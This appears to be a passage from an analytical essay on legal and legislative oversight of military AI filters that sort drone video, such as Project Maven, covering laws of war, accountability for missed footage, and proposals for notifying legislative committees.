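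The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviews counter-terrorism programmes. It has published detailed reports on communications surveillance but, as far as is known, none on Maven. Its remit would fit a filter used to search for Islamic State fighters better than one used in a war against another country. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving one when a quorum required three.

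Congress has broader powers, including control of Maven's budget, but different committees oversee different parts of the programme. The intelligence committees oversee the NGA, and the armed services committees oversee the Pentagon's AI office. When the Maven platform moved from the NGA to the AI office in 2026, the main responsibility in Congress probably moved to the armed services committees.

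US law also requires the executive to notify committees of some operations. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these duties. The Pentagon must give written notice of a sensitive military operation, such as an attempt to kill or capture a particular person, within 48 hours, and must brief the defence committees on offensive cyber operations once a quarter. The paper omits a separate law that requires written notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. A committee could hear about a drone strike within two days without learning that new software had selected the footage it was based on.

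| Overseer | What it covers | How it obtains records | Published work closest to a drone video filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCO | Covert powers of about 600 UK authorities | Inspections and a power to compel disclosure | Criteria for inspecting AI |
| CTIVD | Dutch civilian and military intelligence services | Legal right of access | Review of filters on intercepted communications |
| Pentagon inspector general | Defense Department programmes | Access to records, and subpoenas | Evaluation of Maven's contracts |
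| Congressional committees | Budgets, intelligence and military operations | Hearings, subpoenas and required notices | Decisions on Maven's budget |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counter-terrorism programmes | Access to agency records | Reports on communications surveillance |

None of these bodies appears to have published a measurement of how much relevant drone footage a filter misses. Some may have measured this in secret, but IPCO's criteria and the inspector general's choice of subject suggest that their reviews usually begin with other questions.

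### Laws that leave out military sorting

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It covers public authorities that use AI for other purposes, so Malik and colleagues overstate this exemption when they write that the Act excludes state actors. If a police force used a military video filter to search for suspects, that use could come under the Act even though the army's use of the same software would not.

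The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, has a similar gap. It excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Ordinary human rights law therefore still applies, but without the convention's rules for AI.

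Rules on autonomous weapons generally concern systems that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Wood and colleagues treat decision-support systems separately, and distinguish those that process intelligence from those that nominate targets. A video filter belongs to the first group, which is further removed from the use of weapons. An army could comply with a rule that a person must approve every strike even if its software had filtered out a clip that would have changed that person's mind.

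Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires states to review new weapons and new "means or methods" of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers software that only informs a decision. A broad reading makes sense where commanders depend on the software to find targets, since a faulty detector can do as much harm as a faulty missile sensor. But a legal review would show how often the software misses targets only if the reviewers asked for recall figures.

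### The duty to verify a target

The existing law of war applies to people who use AI, even without a special rule for it. Under Article 57 of the same protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it is. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

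"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Suppose planners have two hours before a strike on a house, and the log lists 60 discarded clips of the house from the previous day. If each clip lasts 40 seconds, an analyst could watch them all in 40 minutes. That check seems feasible, and it might show children arriving. If the target were a truck leaving in five minutes, the analyst could watch only seven clips, and the law would not require watching the rest.

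The agency's earlier decisions affect what is feasible later. If the drone has overwritten the discarded video, the planners cannot check it however much time they have. They could argue that they did everything possible that day, while a critic could answer that the army itself had made verification harder. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, which gives the critic a basis for applying the law to choices about storage and thresholds, though how far the duty extends to them is unsettled.

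The ICRC holds that legal duties in an attack belong to people, who cannot transfer them to software. In its 2019 position paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict*, it accepted that AI could help commanders make better decisions and reduce harm to civilians. It also warned that the same tools could lead to worse decisions, particularly if people relied on them too heavily or had too little time to assess the results. A high score in a ranked queue therefore cannot replace verification. If the map shows no civilians near a house, planners still have to consider whether the detector would have found any.

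The duty covers only some of the harm a filter can cause. It protects civilians from an army's attacks, but not the army's own patrol from an ambush the filter missed. Such misses are matters of military discipline and competence, so an overseer concerned only with the law could ignore them.

### Who answers for a hidden clip

The analyst is the easiest person to blame because the analyst's name is on the report. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its builders.

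One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve was stuck open, but operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone out. The light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Similarly, an analyst who sees no flags on the screen may conclude that nothing is there, when the screen shows only that the software has reported nothing.

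Babuta and colleagues describe a related risk that they call "responsibilisation". When rules are unclear, an organisation may leave each user to decide what is ethically acceptable, and the user then takes the blame for a wrong decision. A rule that analysts must exercise judgement could have this effect if they have 20 seconds per decision and cannot open the discarded footage.

There is a good reply to part of this argument. Analysts do have some control, and in Skitka's flight experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. If agencies excused analysts whenever software was involved, analysts might check less. A fairer rule would hold them responsible for footage they saw and had time to examine, and look elsewhere for the cause when the software hid the clip:

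| Failure | Who was best placed to prevent it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst accepts a wrong label on a clear picture | The analyst, if there was time to check | The clip and viewing times |
| A high threshold hides a relevant clip | The officer who approved the threshold | The score and settings |
| Nobody samples the discarded footage | The agency's leadership | Audit plans and staffing |
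| A supplier conceals that its detector fails in snow | The supplier | Test results and messages to the agency |
| Planners ignore available footage of a target | The commander responsible for the strike | The time available and what planners opened |

#### Commanders and the state

Criminal law will seldom settle the matter. Malik and colleagues explain why knowing about a system's weaknesses may not make a commander guilty of the crimes that follow. In the 2004 Blaškić case, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected a negligence standard. It held that a superior must have had information giving notice of offences, and that knowing of some risk, "however low", was not enough. A report that a detector misses a fifth of all trucks would hardly meet that test. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter on military commanders because it also covers what they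 "should have known", but a prosecutor would still have to prove a crime, and many mistaken strikes are not crimes.

It is easier to hold the state responsible. Under the international rules on state responsibility, the acts of a country's armed forces count as acts of the state, so a government cannot escape liability by blaming a program. Malik and colleagues also cite the law professor Rebecca Crootof, who proposes "war torts" for autonomous weapons, under which a state would answer for serious harm even if no individual had committed a crime. This could help victims of a strike based on filtered footage, but they would still have to show that the strike had harmed them unlawfully or fell within the new rule, and the state would hold most of the evidence.

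#### The supplier

A supplier may be the only party that knows how its model was trained. After the Minab strike, Palantir maintained that it was not responsible for the data in its system. That position is reasonable if the customer supplied a false record, but it would be much less convincing if a supplier had trained a detector on too few images of motorcycles and had not disclosed it.

In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects suppliers of military equipment from some claims over faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers more reason to disclose known faults than to look for unknown ones, so an agency would do better to require recall tests in the contract.

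### Two black boxes

The law professor Ashley Deeks, a former White House legal adviser, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that military AI places one black box inside another. The inner box is the model, whose calculations even its developers may not be able to explain, and the outer box is the classified setting in which the agency uses it. Legislators, courts and the public already struggle to see into the outer box, and AI makes it harder for even the officials inside it to explain how a decision was reached.

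Bellaby (2024) argues in *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'* that the secrecy of intelligence work prevents both external review and critical reflection inside the agency. Secrecy does limit what researchers can learn. For *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) had to rely on public information, most of it about American agencies. They report that a University of Missouri model searched 35,000 square miles of China for missile sites with 90 per cent accuracy, about the same as human analysts, and eighty times faster. They could report this because the Missouri researchers had published their results. Agencies publish no comparable results for the filters they use in operations.

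Bellaby's claim is too broad. IPCO has read documents that a minister wanted to withhold, and after an outside review the Dutch services have promised to extend their logging. A cleared overseer can get past the outer box of official secrecy, but the public then has to trust the overseer's account.

The inner box may also matter less for a filter than for other military AI, because a filter has a simple job and inspectors can test it on known trucks without understanding its calculations. Deeks's concern is stronger when an overseer wants to know why the filter missed a truck or whether it will fail in a new country. The overseer could not answer either question from tests in the desert, but might be able to with an explanation of how the model works.

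### Notifying legislatures

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a security-cleared legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising any offensive cyber system that can act without a person approving each operation and might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible and had assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. It would identify the intended targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could then question the reviewers in private and publish an edited finding.

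An agency could easily fill a notice with empty assurances, so the proposal relies on the questioning, where false answers are harder to keep consistent than they are on a form. Malik and colleagues borrow a distinction that the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz drew in 1984 between "police-patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for problems, and "fire-alarm" oversight, in which they wait for complaints. Fire-alarm oversight takes less effort and is therefore more common. A filter's misses seldom prompt complaints, but a dated notice would give legislators a reason to investigate without waiting for one.

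#### Existing bars on scrutiny

Malik and colleagues examined six oversight bodies, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. All but India's have legal access to some classified material, or at least a right to information, and can meet in private. Several of the same laws, however, keep the committees away from particular operations:

| Country | Main obstacle to receiving the notice |
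|---|---|
| United States | Covert action is covered, but many military operations follow other rules |
| Britain | Committee and prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| Australia | Law excludes particular past, current and proposed operations |
| France | Law excludes ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany | Committee oversees intelligence services, not the army's cyber forces |
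| India | No legal right to classified operational briefings |

They conclude that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could now receive such a notice. To check their reading of the laws, they had three instances of a language model classify the same bodies, and all three reached a similar conclusion. But the model matched the paper's classification in only 53 per cent of cells, and its instances could share a misunderstanding. The British rule is also looser than the paper suggests. The law lets the committee consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to or if an agency volunteers the information, though both exceptions depend on the government's goodwill.

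The paper uses Canada as a model for reform. A Canadian minister can block the review of an ongoing activity if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee at the start, so that someone outside the government would already have the record when the review became possible.

#### Adapting the proposal to a filter

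As written, the proposal would not cover drone video, because a filter does not attack anything or act in cyberspace. A legislature could adapt it by requiring a notice whenever an agency starts using software to withhold footage from analysts. In the notice, the agency could report the filter's measured recall, the test conditions, how many discarded clips reviewers had opened, and how long it would keep the rest.

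Reporting a filter's recall to a committee would be easier in one respect than notifying it of cyber operations. The same filter may serve hundreds of operations, so a committee could ask about its recall without asking about any one of them. British and Australian legal bars on committees' inquiries into particular operations would then be less of an obstacle. Agencies might still object that the figures reveal operational methods, and a committee without jurisdiction over the armed forces still could not examine their filters.

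Secrecy would limit what a committee could publish. If an armed group learned that a detector missed 30 per cent of motorcycles, it could switch to motorcycles to make detection less likely. The exact figures should therefore stay classified, but a public summary could safely state whether anyone outside the programme had tested the filter and whether the filter had met the agency's own standard.

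The notice need not slow operations, since the agency could send it up to 72 hours after the decision. But requiring one notice per target would have produced about 342 a day during the 38-day campaign in Iran, too many for any committee to read properly. One notice per software version would be more manageable, though a trial like Maven's first could still produce several in a week. A workable rule might require a new notice only when the agency moved the filter to a different region, added a major class of target, or found that recall had fallen below a set level.

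Malik and colleagues recognise that a government could avoid their requirement by never formally deciding that a system qualified. An agency could also avoid it by calling its filter a viewing aid. They recommend attaching the duty to the authorisation, so that officials cannot avoid it by skipping a later assessment. For drone video, the duty could begin when software starts hiding clips, whatever the agency calls the software.

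Legislators would still have to read the notices and question technical staff about them, which takes time and wins few votes. A committee that filed the notices unread would add paperwork without finding any misses. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no direct test of whether such questioning works in classified oversight.
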